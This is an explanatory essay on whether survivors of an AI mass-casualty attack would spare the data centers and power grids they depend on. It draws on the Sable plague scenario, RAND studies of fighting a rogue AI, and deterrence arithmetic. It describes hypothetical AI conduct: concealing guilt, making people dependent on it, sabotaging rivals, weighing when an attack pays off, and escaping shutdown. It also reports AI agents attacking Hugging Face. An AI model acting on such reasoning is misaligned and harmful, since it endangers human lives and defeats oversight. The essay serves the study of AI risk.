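# Would survivors of an AI attack destroy the data centers and power grids they need to recover?

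## The choice survivors would face

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain lasting control over human affairs against the wishes of the people who previously held it. In some of the many versions that writers on AI safety have described, an AI carries out a mass-casualty attack, which kills a large share of a population within a short time, and part of humanity survives. The survivors are the governments, armed forces and people still able to act afterwards.

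Survivors would have an obvious reason to destroy the computers running the AI. But those computers are in data centers powered by electricity grids, and the same grids, and perhaps some of the same data centers, keep the survivors' hospitals, freight, payments and telephones working. According to what may be called the dependence argument, survivors would therefore spare this infrastructure, and an AI could plan on that. No such attack has ever happened, so the argument is untested.

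### How the situation could arise

Many takeover stories end before anyone faces this choice. An article by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, retells one from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, in which researchers connect a self-improving AI to the internet, the economy booms, and then one day everyone in the world dies at once. A reader objects in a comment on the article that no plan in history has gone so perfectly. The reader argues that once people discovered the AI, a conventional war would decide the outcome, and that an AI would lose such a war today because it needs electricity and humans do not.

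That last point is only half right. People lived without electricity for most of history, but in far smaller numbers and with tools and skills that most have since given up. If the commenter is right that the attack would fall short, the situation looks like this:

1. An AI carries out a mass-casualty attack, and some governments and armed forces remain able to act.
2. The AI still runs in data centers that take power from the grid.
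3. The same infrastructure provides services that are indispensable to the survivors, in the sense that they cannot replace them before the loss does serious harm.
4. The survivors can leave the infrastructure running, destroy it, or isolate it, which means cutting a site's power or network connection without destroying it.

The third step matters most, and it can fail. Some data centers may run AI models, some ordinary software such as banking and hospital records, and some both. Where the AI runs separately from the services survivors need, they can attack it with little harm to themselves. They can also do so where they have a substitute for those services, such as an older system, another site or human labor.

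It is less clear why an AI would attack if it expected survivors. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives a motive for killing everyone, which is to guarantee that people pose no further threat. The paper also describes how an AI that still depended on human labor, perhaps because robotics had not advanced far enough, could gain power more quietly, such as by influencing leaders and paying people to carry out tasks. An attack that left survivors fits neither case very well, but it could result from a failed attempt at extinction or from an AI that wanted a weakened humanity to keep working.

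In that last case, AI and the survivors depend on each other. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) examines the hope that humans will keep their bargaining power because AI will go on needing what they supply, and concludes that such partnerships are unstable once AI is far more capable than people. But while AI still needed them, survivors who operated the power stations could threaten to stop working, which is a milder threat than bombing the stations.

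### Where the dependence argument comes from

The idea is older than computers. In Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), a scholar argues that if people lost all their machines, tools and mechanical knowledge at once, the human race would die out within weeks. He means this as a cause for alarm, and his countrymen respond by destroying their newer machines and keeping the older ones.

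The best-known wording comes from Theodore Kaczynski, who killed three people and wounded many others in a 17-year bombing campaign. In his manifesto, printed by The Washington Post (1995), he imagines people handing more and more decisions to machines because the machines decide better, until people are "so dependent on them that turning them off would amount to suicide." Bill Joy (2000), a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, quoted the passage in *Why the future doesn't need us* after coming across it in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, but saw some merit in the passage's reasoning.

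Kaczynski, however, was describing a slow drift in which the machines attack nobody and, he says outright, need not seize power. If people don't turn them off, they go on living under the machines' decisions. After a mass-casualty attack, the alternative to turning them off may be death, so the comparison with suicide is much weaker. Elsewhere in the Post's text, Kaczynski also accepts that many people would die if industrial society broke down suddenly, because the world's population can no longer feed itself without advanced technology, yet he wants the breakdown anyway. He was a fanatic, and governments are mostly not run by such people, but his case shows that someone can believe the harm would be enormous and still be willing to cause it.

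Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, makes a different argument about dependence in *What failure looks like* (2019). He imagines a society that automates until it "could not recover from a correlated automation failure", in which many automated systems go wrong together. Until then, AI systems that seek influence gain it by being useful. Once society reaches that point, Christiano argues, they have more to gain from holding influence after a catastrophe than from staying on good terms with existing institutions. This does not require any human to decide against a strike. Christiano adds that a large effort to reduce the dependence beforehand might be very expensive.

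In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he described people who have delegated most of the world's work to AI and then want to reverse the change. They have no other options left, and the AI could also stop them. The dependence argument concerns the first obstacle, the lack of options. If the AI can prevent a strike, it doesn't matter whether people would hold back from one.

### What survivors do and what the AI expects

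The dependence argument makes two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that survivors would hold back after an attack. The second is that the AI, before attacking, expects them to hold back. ("Expects" need not imply a humanlike state of mind, only that the system's planning gives a strike on its data centers some probability.) An AI could forecast restraint, attack, and lose its data centers within a day. It could also forecast a strike and never attack, even though governments would in fact have hesitated.

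Deterrence means preventing an act by making the actor expect to lose more from the response than it gains from the act. Survivors' actual choice therefore affects deterrence only to the extent that the AI can predict it, for instance from how governments have behaved before.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI's prospects are worth 60 to it if it does not attack, 100 if it attacks and nobody strikes back, and 0 if it attacks and a strike destroys it. If q is the probability it assigns to a strike, attacking is worth 100 × (1 − q), which is more than 60 whenever q is below 40%. An AI that put q at 20%, because it thought the survivors were too dependent to strike, would expect to gain by attacking.

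Suppose the AI also expects people to shut it down even if it behaves, so that its prospects without an attack are worth only 20. It then does better by attacking as long as q is below 80%. A readiness to strike therefore deters the AI much better if it can expect to be left alone as long as it does no harm. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models the relation between people and the AI as a two-player game similar to a security dilemma, in which one side's precautions give the other a reason to move first. In the paper's model, a fully aligned agent, one whose goals match those of the people overseeing it, never fights, however likely a shutdown is, so deterrence matters only for AI systems with other goals.

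*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that deterrence is unlikely to work on such a system because it requires an adversary that perceives threats, weighs costs and changes its behavior, which an uncontrolled AI probably would not do. That conclusion seems too hasty, because the paper also assumes that the AI is self-preserving, and a self-preserving system has something to lose. The paper's stronger argument is that force may lose its effect once an AI can copy itself and secure its own computing power and energy. If a strike left the AI in the example with prospects worth 50 instead of 0, attacking would again be worthwhile until q reached 80%, this time because the strike did too little damage.

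*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the best-known proposal for deterrence by threatening data centers, is about deterring governments rather than an AI. It describes a standoff in which major powers discourage one another from pursuing destabilizing AI projects, because each could sabotage the others' projects. Governments would receive the threat before any AI had killed anyone. Even if that standoff held, it would be little evidence of how an AI would judge the resolve of people who had just lived through an attack.

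### Punishment and prevention

Survivors might destroy data centers and power grids to punish the AI or to stop it from attacking again. Punishment after an attack would gain them nothing. It would not bring back the dead, and more people would die when the power failed. A government could threaten punishment in advance to try to deter an attack, but it would have good reason not to carry out the threat afterward, and an AI capable of planning the attack could presumably predict that. Nuclear strategists have long recognized the same problem, since a state that has already lost its cities saves nobody by destroying its enemy's.

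People do sometimes punish others out of anger or on principle, even when it hurts them too, so the AI could not rule out that survivors would destroy the data centers and power grids. But that possibility is a weak basis for deterrence.

If the AI will probably attack again, survivors have a reason to strike for their own safety, whether or not anyone had promised to retaliate. The dependence argument is therefore much stronger against punishment than against prevention, where the decision depends on how the deaths from lost services compare with the danger removed. Survivors of an AI attack that killed a large part of humanity would have good grounds for thinking the AI dangerous. That might change if the attack had a clear and limited aim, and survivors came to believe that the AI had no further reason to kill. Their only reason to strike would then be punishment, and they would probably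 hold back.

### When a strike saves lives

The comparison can be put as a rule. Let N be the number of survivors and D the number who would die from lost services after a strike. Let p0 be the probability that the AI kills everyone still alive if the survivors do not strike, and p1 the probability that it does so even if they strike.

Without a strike, the expected number of people who live is (1 − p0) × N. With a strike, D people die from the loss of services, and the remaining N − D live with probability 1 − p1, so the expected number is (1 − p1) × (N − D). The strike saves lives on balance when

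(1 − p1) × (N − D) > (1 − p0) × N.

Dividing both sides by N and by (1 − p1), and rearranging, gives

**D/N < (p0 − p1) / (1 − p1).**

The right-hand side is the break-even share, the largest share of survivors who could die from lost services without the strike killing more people than it saves. If the strike does not reduce the danger, p1 equals p0 and the share is zero. If the AI is certain to destroy everyone unless survivors strike, and the strike has any chance of working, the share is 100%, so the strike is worthwhile unless the loss of services would kill every survivor.

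The cases below all take 100 million survivors. Every number in them is invented.

| Case | p0 | p1 | Break-even share | Deaths at break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI is certainly the culprit and the strike works fairly well | 30% | 10% | 22% | about 22 million |
| As above, but the AI is only 50% likely to be the culprit | 15% | 5% | 10.5% | about 10.5 million |
| The AI is certainly the culprit but the strike barely works | 30% | 25% | 6.7% | about 6.7 million |

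In the first case, the expected number of survivors is 70 million if nobody strikes. A strike that killed 22 million people would leave 78 million with a 90% chance of surviving, or just over 70 million expected survivors.

The second case halves both probabilities. This assumes, for simplicity, that if the AI did not carry out the attack, neither it nor anyone else poses a danger. Doubt about the culprit then cuts the acceptable loss by roughly half. Survivors would likely have such doubt, because working out who or what carried out an attack is one of the hard problems in the RAND Corporation's studies of fighting a rogue AI.

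The third case yields the lowest figure, even though the survivors there are certain who was responsible. If an AI has copies in many places, bombing some of them removes little of the danger, so even a modest number of deaths from lost power would outweigh the benefit. A defender of the dependence argument might do better to emphasize this point than the services survivors depend on.

Isolating the data centers could save almost as many lives as destroying them. Suppose, in the first case, that destroying them and the grid connections around them would kill 15 million people and reduce the danger to 10%. The expected number who live is 90% of 85 million, or 76.5 million. Suppose that isolating the same sites would kill only 5 million, because engineers could soon restore the services people needed most, but would reduce the danger only to 20%. The expected number is then 80% of 95 million,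 or 76 million. Both options are better than doing nothing, and isolation leaves the survivors free to destroy the sites later if it fails. An AI that expected survivors to be reluctant to bomb their own grid would still have to consider that they might switch off parts of it.

None of this says how large D would really be. For that one has to look at what has happened when people lost electricity.

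### What the rule leaves out

The rule counts only people alive at the time. If the AI kills the survivors, no future generations will be born, and many people would count that as a further loss. If survivors value the continuation of humanity as much as another 100 million lives, the break-even number of deaths in the first case doubles to about 44 million. A higher value raises that number further, up to the point where so many would die that the remaining people might not recover. Concern for future generations therefore favors striking, provided the strike itself does not threaten recovery.

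Time pressure is harder to include. Officials would have to guess at p0 and p1 within days or hours, with damaged communications and possibly with advice from software they no longer trusted. Waiting would lower D as engineers brought substitutes into service, but it would also give the AI longer to act. The probabilities also depend on D, because a hungry population without telephones is easier to kill.

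The rule also assumes that the decision-maker wants to save as many lives as possible, but leaders have interests of their own. Some would be in shelters with generators and stored food, so losing the grid would affect them less than the public. Others might depend on keeping the power on for what authority they had left, and would delay a strike even when striking sooner would save more lives.

Finally, each surviving state would have its own N and D. A country that hosted few data centers could gain as much safety as any other from destroying those abroad while losing far less, and it might act without asking permission. If one state's strike were enough to cripple the AI, the outcome would rest with whichever government was able to strike and depended least on the targets. If the AI ran in many countries and all of them had to act, the most reluctant government could make the attempt fail.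 An AI relying on restraint would have to know which situation it was in and predict how the deciding government would act a few days after a catastrophe.

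## A published scenario: the plague that only AI can treat

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, and Nate Soares is its president. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that if anyone uses present methods to build an AI far more capable than people, it will kill all of humanity. The middle chapters tell a story of how that might happen, in which an AI called Sable causes a pandemic. People then turn the world's AI chips over to a version of Sable because they need it to treat the sick. They keep the AI running while its attack is killing them, as the dependence argument predicts, but for rather different reasons.

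### What happens in the story

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a company called Galvanic trains an AI called Sable and releases it to corporate customers. A copy escapes the company's control, and Sable also gets its own design into Sable-mini, the smaller version that Galvanic releases to the public. Sable would benefit from making itself smarter, but it can't yet do so without risking a change in its goals. It therefore needs ordinary data centers for a long time, and the main danger to it comes from rival AI systems, including some in military laboratories it cannot reach.

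Killing everyone would not help Sable, because the power would go out and nobody would maintain the data centers, as Scott Alexander explains in his review of the book on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Sable needs to weaken people's control while keeping the infrastructure working, so it settles on a disease that lets it choose whom to save.

The disease starts as a mild infection, spreads around the world before anyone understands it, and some weeks later gives its victims several kinds of cancer. Existing drugs treat only some of these cancers and are in short supply. Sable-mini can propose a cure for one patient after about an hour of analysis, so the world devotes every GPU (the type of chip that runs most AI models) to running it. Researchers halve the time per patient within a week. Even so, a tenth of the world's population is dead after six months, including a disproportionate number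 of AI researchers.

With so many workers gone, people no longer resist automation. A year later, the cancers come back despite treatment, and factories start making humanoid robots to do the jobs of people who died. Three years after leaving Galvanic's laboratory, Sable understands its own workings well enough to improve itself without losing its goals. It rapidly becomes a superintelligence and no longer needs people, and those who remain die.

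### Why nobody strikes

The authorities blame a researcher at a virology institute in San Francisco and arrest him. He says that he was trying to make a beneficial virus and that his AI suggested the idea, but in the logs, the AI model he used repeatedly warns him against the plan. Anyone who trusts those logs would blame the researcher's recklessness and have no reason to suspect an AI.

People know Sable-mini as the source of their treatments, so a proposal to shut down data centers would sound to them like closing hospitals during an epidemic.

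Because each patient needs an hour of computing, a data center's value can also be measured in lives. Suppose a site runs 10,000 copies of Sable-mini (an invented number), each handling one patient an hour. It would then design treatments for 240,000 people a day. If all of the world's 8.3 billion people fell ill together and needed treatment within a month, it would take about 11.5 million copies running day and night. As long as more patients are waiting than the chips can handle, each day without the site leaves another 240,000 people untreated, and some of them will die.

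The return of the cancers matters as much as the hour it takes to design each treatment. Because the cancers keep returning, patients keep needing the chips for new treatments. If one treatment were enough, the survivors could switch off the data centers after a single round with much less harm.

Finally, the deaths themselves increase the demand for machines, because human labor is the obvious substitute and the disease is killing the workers. Waiting helps in most disasters, but here a government that puts off the decision for a year will leave its country more dependent on machines than before.

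### Concealment does most of the work

Removing these steps one at a time shows that concealment keeps Sable safe. If the disease had an ordinary cure but people still blamed the researcher, nobody would strike, because governments don't bomb data centers over a crime they think a scientist committed. If people knew about Sable but still needed its treatments, they would face the choice that the dependence argument is about, and the story never shows anyone making that choice. The medical dependence explains why people hand over more computing and why they might not want to hear an accusation against the machine.

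Dependence would matter more if survivors suspected the AI but had no proof. Suppose a guilty AI is certain to kill everyone eventually, as Sable does, and a strike would halve that danger. If a tenth of the survivors would die without the treatments, then by the break-even rule a strike saves lives on balance once they are more than about 18% sure the AI is guilty. If half would die, they need to be more than two-thirds sure. One good piece of intelligence might make a government 18% sure, but reaching two-thirds would be much harder, especially if the investigators rely on Sable-mini to analyze the evidence.

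If they learned the whole truth, the rule would, on these assumptions, favor a strike however many patients it killed, since all of them would die anyway. The actual decision would be messier, because a person with cancer who expects treatment next week would give little weight to a calculation about the species, and some of the officials deciding would be patients too.

Instead of bombing the data centers, the survivors could also isolate them from the network, leave the power on, and have staff carry patients' records in and treatment designs out. They would then be taking medicine designed by the system that made them ill, but most people with a fatal disease would probably accept that. Sable could respond by supplying worthless treatments, but then the survivors would have no reason to spare the chips.

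The need for treatment would probably still protect the data centers for a while after people discovered what Sable-mini is, because the patients would in effect be hostages. But the protection would be much weaker than before, because people who had given Sable-mini every chip they had, believing it was saving them, would start looking for another way to treat the disease the same day.

### The AI needs workers too

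A post by the research group AI Impacts argues that an AI that murdered all humans would be committing suicide. It responds to Yudkowsky's 2022 scenario in which everybody on Earth falls over dead within the same second. Data centers depend on a power grid that people run, and the grid has many parts that break and need replacing. GPUs last about five to seven years. Making new ones requires one of the most complicated supply chains in the world, and much of the knowledge needed exists only in engineers' heads.

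The post also considers how the AI might get these jobs done. It might work out how to do them all itself, but to be confident of that it would have to practice, and people would notice an AI running its own chip plant far more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. It might enslave or persuade skilled workers, but there are many of them, spread all over the world. One reader commented that the post overstates the difficulties because it never tries to solve the problem from the AI's side, and that the interesting question is how long an AI would go on needing people.

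SuperSummary, a publisher of study guides, reads the plague as a way for Sable, the book's AI, to preserve the workers who maintain the data centers. The disease has to be slow and treatable so that enough people stay alive and at work until Sable can replace them. The supply-chain objection therefore does not refute the story.

It is harder to say whether enough of the right people would survive. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Timothy B. Lee, who writes about AI and robotics, Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them. If a tenth of humanity died, about 7.5 billion people would be left, so the number of survivors would not be the problem.

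A loss of skills could slow the recovery. Lee says that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants. He also points out that the work is spread across many places, so a resource from a mine in Chile requires somebody at that mine. Because Sable controls the treatment, it could favor the specialists it needs. Governments would probably put power engineers near the front of the queue anyway, so the favoritism need not look suspicious.

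The two disagree widely about how long the need would last. Their forecasts are for what Cotra calls self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems that could maintain themselves and keep growing in number if every human died. Cotra (2026) had called this plausible within five to ten years in *Self-sufficient AI*, and now thinks it more likely than not within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years. Building the robots alone could take years. If factories built 10,000 capable humanoid robots in one year and doubled their output every year after that, they would need about ten years to build ten million.

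In the story, Sable needs only three years because it doesn't wait for robots to take over every job. People and robots keep the infrastructure running together until Sable can improve itself, and it then invents microscopic machines that build copies of themselves. AI Impacts gives a GPU a working life of more than three years, so many of the existing chips might last that long without replacement. Inventing the machines is the hard part. Cotra takes seriously the possibility that a very capable AI would skip conventional robotics in a way like this, while Lee thinks the new technology might take decades to develop. If it did, Sable would have to keep its secret that long from people who could stop working if they found out.

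The survivors' leverage shrinks as machines take over more of the work. Once an AI needs only thousands or hundreds of people, Cotra says, it could get by with a small number of coerced workers or willing defectors. Survivors would be in a far better position if they discovered the truth in the first six months than in the third year.

### Would nobody suspect the AI?

In the scenario, Sable's plague lasts for years without anyone suspecting an autonomous AI, and intelligence agencies that detect its cyberattacks always blame human hackers. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, considers these assumptions unrealistic today and even less plausible in a future where AI is as capable as Sable, since by then the public may have lived through job losses, autonomous weapons and other visible disruptions.

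This objection is the most damaging to the dependence argument, because Sable's safety depends on concealment. The plot makes the objection stronger, since the arrested researcher says from the beginning that an AI gave him the idea. It is hard to believe that every investigator in the world would drop that lead because one model's logs looked clean.

In *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a massive effort to secure laboratories and computer networks would probably not help much, because a superintelligence with any way to do good in the world also has a way to do harm. They think the realistic time to stop it is before anyone creates it. This argument fits the end of the story better than the middle, because during the plague Sable still cannot improve itself and still runs in buildings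 that people could switch off. Precautions that only slowed it down, or made somebody suspicious, could matter a great deal in those three years.

Reviewers also doubt that there would be only one such system. Alexander objects that the book invents a new training technique that makes a single AI dangerous all at once, whereas he would expect many competing AIs to improve gradually over years. Kraus adds that billions of highly competent AI agents could exist by the time a superintelligence appears, and that some might help people resist it. If Anyone Builds It says it has only one AI as smart as Sable partly for the sake of realism. Rivals could weaken the shield, because another company's model might design the treatments in Sable's place and might also help survivors find the culprit. The story accounts for this by having Sable sabotage competing companies before the plague begins.

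The story also assumes that the survivors already have the vaccine technology and robotic factories to make a personal cure once Sable-mini has designed it, so who lives depends on computing time. The publication Transformer called claims that AI now discovers cancer vaccines "a huge stretch". Developers of a Moderna cancer vaccine did use machine learning, but its first clinical trial started in September 2022, after years of earlier work. If trials or manufacturing were the slow step during a plague, the chips would sit idle for part of the day, and losing some of them would cause fewer deaths.

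### The 80,000 Hours version

The AI in Context team at the nonprofit 80,000 Hours retold the story in a 40-minute video. The team lists its changes in *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and says it made most of them to simplify the plot or make Sable more like current AI systems. A few of the changes affect whether survivors could strike.

The pandemic has several waves in the book, which the team lists among the plot points it simplified or cut. Without repeated waves, people need the AI for less time, so their reason for sparing it ends sooner.

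The video also turns Sable into many separate copies. In the book, it is like a single mind spread across all its machines, and it becomes more capable as it runs on more of them at once. Isolating data centers from one another would badly weaken the book's Sable, because each fragment would be less capable than the whole. The video's copies would lose contact with each other but keep their individual abilities, so survivors would have to find and deal with all of them.

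The team also changed the book's separate Sable-mini for simplicity. A smaller medical model seems to let survivors compromise by shutting down Sable and keeping the smaller model. In the book this compromise would fail because Sable designed Sable-mini, but survivors might not know that and could waste time on it.

The video's companion page, 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, lists references on how realistic the story is. They cover what AI systems do or might do, such as resisting shutdown, scheming and improving themselves. None is about how governments would respond to the plague.

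### An illustration, and its limits

Yudkowsky and Soares say in the book that the plot's details are speculative and that they predict only the ending, just as one can predict losing to a strong chess program without knowing its moves. In If Anyone Builds It's *Why did you pick this setup?*, they call the story "more plausible, and thus less realistic," because real events are full of odd details that would strain belief in fiction. They add that their case rests on the arguments in the first part of the book, and that they would have liked to tell a hundred such stories to show how many paths lead to the same ending.

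The story gives a consistent account of how an AI that still needs people could have a motive to harm them without killing them all, and could end up with more computing power than before. It doesn't show how likely any of this is. The scenario requires a hidden culprit, a disease that only this AI can treat, and a workforce that lasts until the machines are ready, and each of those could fail.

That hardly matters for the book's thesis, because the book argues that almost every other path also ends in extinction. If Anyone Builds It's *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* says that the story is deliberately an especially slow and comprehensible version, and that Galvanic could plausibly have just told Sable to improve itself, which would have taken the story straight from its opening to superintelligence. There would then have been no plague and no survivors waiting for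 treatment. The dependence argument, however, needs survivors who rely on the AI and are able to attack it, and the only such people in the book never learn that they have a reason to attack it.

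## RAND's studies of fighting a rogue AI

The RAND Corporation, a US research organization that became known for its work on nuclear strategy, has studied what a government could do if it knew that an AI was attacking, which the people in the Sable story don't. In late 2025 it published a paper on some of the most drastic technical options, and a report on an exercise in which officials and analysts played the US government during an attack by AI agents. Neither covers the aftermath of a mass-casualty attack, but both are relevant to how much of its own infrastructure a country would give up to stop an AI, which determines whether the dependence argument holds.

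### Electromagnetic pulse

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers three ways to fight an AI that has spread around the world: electromagnetic pulse, shutting down the internet, and releasing other AI programs against it. He chose them because the United States could conceivably carry them out alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. He left out bombing power stations and data centers because, after a brief look, he thought it would be hard to do on a global scale. His imagined AI can function without human maintainers, so people would gain nothing by refusing to work for it, whereas they could with Sable.

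A high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP) is a burst of radiation from a nuclear explosion high above the ground, which can damage electronics and power lines over a wide area. Vermeer thinks a HEMP attack would make sense only if four assumptions held:

1. The pulse would damage enough of the electronics the AI relies on.
2. The United States would have enough suitable weapons and the means to deliver them.
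3. The attack would hurt the AI's ability to achieve its objectives more than it hurt humanity's efforts to survive.
4. Other nuclear powers would not respond with a massive attack of their own.

The third assumption comes closest to the dependence argument, but it is more about the rest of the fight than the immediate deaths. People might need their computers, telephones and power to deal with whatever the AI did next. If the AI could recover from backups or still had shielded robots, a pulse would leave people without these tools while the AI could keep fighting.

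This makes the condition stricter than a comparison of deaths. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI has a 30% chance of killing everyone if people do nothing, and that a pulse would raise the chance to 35% because it would damage people's defenses more than it damaged the AI. Using the pulse would then be a mistake even if nobody died from the loss of power.

The first assumption adds to the problem because buildings weaken the pulse. Vermeer cites guidance that a windowless building with metal siding cuts the field strength inside about tenfold, and he suspects that large computing facilities may be well shielded. Power lines are more vulnerable because longer wires pick up more of the energy. A HEMP attack might therefore bring down the grid but leave many of the AI's chips intact. The AI would lose grid power too, but data centers, unlike most homes, usually have backup generators.

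Vermeer estimates that it would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations to cover an area the size of the contiguous United States at high field strength, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. An attack on this scale would look like the start of a nuclear war to other governments. They might fire back unless they had agreed to it beforehand and believed what they were told.

He concludes that all four assumptions are extremely unlikely to hold, especially if the effect has to be global. He says that authorities who know which sites the AI is using might instead cut power to a cluster of data centers or to a region. He mentions this only in passing, since his paper leaves out local measures, but it matters here because the dependence argument is strongest when the only choices are to leave the infrastructure alone or to destroy it.

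### Shutting down the internet

An internet shutdown is meant to stop an AI from copying itself to new places and coordinating its copies. At least in its milder forms, it would cause no physical damage. But factories, utilities, banks, emergency services, traffic control and armed forces all use the internet. Vermeer expects a shutdown without preparation to cause massive economic harm and significant harm to people's well-being, depending on which services failed and for how long.

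He also doubts that shutting down the internet would work. The internet has many redundant connections, owned by companies in many countries, and a capable AI might find routes that people had missed. Even a successful shutdown would only stop the AI from spreading. People would still have to remove it from every machine it had reached, and organize that work without the internet.

Vermeer accepts that the enormous damage from a HEMP attack could be worthwhile if the AI threatened human survival and the attack would stop it. The same reasoning would surely apply to an internet shutdown, which is less destructive. So doubt about whether a shutdown would work seems to be a stronger reason for a government to hold back than the damage it would do, as was true of the barely effective strike described in the first section.

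### What players wanted to switch off

RAND's exercise gives some idea of which measures officials would choose. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four two-hour runs, which RAND held over two months starting in spring 2025. In each run, 11 to 14 people played the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former US government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and other research organizations. One group was all officials.

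In the first turn, a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. There are reports of similar attacks around the world, and nobody knows who is behind them. By the second turn, a week later, investigators have confirmed that AI agents carried out the attack on their own. The agents have since spread worldwide and begun taking control of factories. They don't communicate, and their motives are unknown.

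Players in every run wanted to shut down infected machines and cut critical infrastructure off from the attack, but they doubted that the government could do it. They asked for ways to shut down only the riskiest systems, and for a list of vulnerable infrastructure to unplug. No such list existed, so they fell back on the critical infrastructure sectors defined by the Department of Homeland Security. Those sectors are a reasonable list of things to protect, but the country can't do without them, so they are a poor guide to what to turn off.

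Smith and colleagues report that players also wanted estimates of the secondary harm their emergency measures would do to society. In terms of the break-even rule, they were asking how many people would die from lost services, and nobody could tell them. Real officials might well lack that estimate too. If so, fear of a large but unknown death toll would have to deter them, rather than the known toll that the dependence argument assumes.

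In every run, players also asked for backup systems for finance, food and health care, because they thought the AI agents had probably compromised much of the existing infrastructure, perhaps beyond easy recovery. This weakens the dependence argument, because people have little reason to spare a power grid that no longer works for them. An AI that wanted the survivors' dependence to protect it would have to keep the services running, which would mean giving up one of its best ways of hurting them.

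Once players knew they faced a rogue AI, every group sought to attack it. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Many players also said an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had already spread so far. So the players were willing to act but lacked narrowly targeted tools.

The lack of narrow tools may restrain a government at first, since an official who can choose only between a blackout and doing nothing has good reason to wait. But players said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them toward more aggressive measures, even disruptive ones. If the attacks continued, a government without narrow tools might use broad ones, and the AI would then lose its data centers in the way most harmful to everyone.

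Civilians as well as governments would decide what to destroy. Smith and colleagues report that players in two of the runs discussed what to ask of the public. Some thought civilians might help by destroying machines that could become dangerous, as a kind of civil defense. Others warned that vigilantes could destroy systems needed to resolve the crisis and make the damage worse. The players never agreed. So a government that wanted to spare infrastructure might also have to protect it from its own citizens. An AI relying on restraint would need many frightened people to hold back, most of whom would never see an estimate of the harm that destroying infrastructure would do.

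### How much the exercise can show

Twenty-six deaths is far from a mass-casualty attack like the plague in the Sable story, which kills more than 800 million people. Losses on that scale could make survivors more willing to strike, because they would have seen what the AI was prepared to do. They could also make survivors more cautious, because fewer engineers would be left to repair the grid afterward. The exercise doesn't show which effect would be larger.

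RAND chose the players for their government experience or their knowledge of AI and national security, so they were not a representative sample of the people who might be in charge. It is also easy to recommend cutting off a city's power in a two-hour meeting when nobody will actually lose electricity. Smith and colleagues designed the exercise to find out what information, tools and plans a government would need, so it is better evidence about those needs than about whether officials would order the power cut.

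A later RAND exercise comes closer in the number of deaths. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten runs, with 119 participants, of a scenario in which an AI-generated virus is accidentally released and causes a global pandemic. But the scenario centers on people misusing AI models, so it tests how a government would handle such a pandemic more than whether the government would strike an AI it relied on.

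### Needing AI to fight AI

In all four runs of the Robot Insurgency exercise, at least some players argued that defending against AI-enabled cyberattacks would require AI-enabled defenses. They wanted a plan for continuing AI research and development while under attack. This gives survivors a defensive reason to spare data centers, in addition to keeping hospitals and food supplies running.

Vermeer examines two speculative versions of such a defense. One is a program that spreads from machine to machine and uses up the computing power the rogue AI needs. The other hunts for the rogue AI and deletes it. He thinks these tools are more likely to work than a pulse or an internet shutdown, but they might themselves escape control, and the restrictions needed to prevent that might leave them too weak to win. The hunting program would have a large advantage because people could give it whole data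 centers, while the rogue AI might have to steal computing power piece by piece.

Survivors who bombed their data centers would throw that advantage away. A government that expected a long fight could therefore hold back for purely military reasons, as an army avoids blowing up a bridge it plans to cross. But this restraint would protect only the data centers that survivors still controlled or hoped to retake. They would also have military reasons to strike a site they knew was running the attacking AI. The AI would benefit mainly if people couldn't tell the two kinds of site apart.

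### Working out who did it

Attribution, or working out who or what carried out the attack, shaped the players' decisions more than anything else. If China was responsible, the players considered the cyberattack an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading.

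Smith and colleagues report that players saw mobilizing against China and asking for its close cooperation as mutually exclusive. A government that chose wrongly could start a conflict with a country whose help was essential. Officials therefore have a strong reason to wait for better evidence, whether or not they depend on the data centers.

In the exercise, they get the answer after a week. A real incident suggests that this is not unreasonably slow. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, between July 11 and 13. On July 20, about a week after the attack ended, OpenAI found that its agents were the likely culprits. OpenAI ran the agents and had its own records to work with, and the country was otherwise functioning normally. Investigators after a mass-casualty attack would have fewer colleagues, worse communications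 and more suspects.

They might also lack a history of smaller incidents to compare it with. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, calls the Hugging Face attack a warning shot (CNAS 2026). It cites Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, who says companies face more pressure to disclose incidents that harm outsiders than incidents confined to a lab's own systems, which can stay hidden. If the AI behind a large attack had misbehaved similarly before, only a few employees of one company might know.

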